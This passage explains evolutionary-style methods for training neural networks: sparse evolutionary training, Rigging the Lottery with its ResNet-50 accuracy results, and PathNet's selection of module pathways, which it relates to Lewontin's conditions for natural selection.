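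Other methods apply variation and selection to connections. In 2018, Mocanu and colleagues introduced *sparse evolutionary training*, which repeatedly removes the weakest connections from a sparse network and adds the same number at random. *Rigging the Lottery* (Evci and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version that adds connections where the gradient is largest. In a ResNet-50 with 80% of its connections missing, a fixed random set of connections gave 70.6% accuracy. Replacing connections at random raised this to 72.9%, and using the gradient to choose the new ones raised it to 74.6%.

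A few methods add copying. *PathNet* (Fernando et al., 2017) uses a large network with many small modules in each layer. A pathway is a list of the modules to use. The method picks two pathways at random from a population, trains each for a while, and overwrites the worse list with a slightly altered copy of the better one. The pathways therefore meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but the method copies only the lists. Gradient descent still trains the modules, and pathways that include the same module share whatever it learns.
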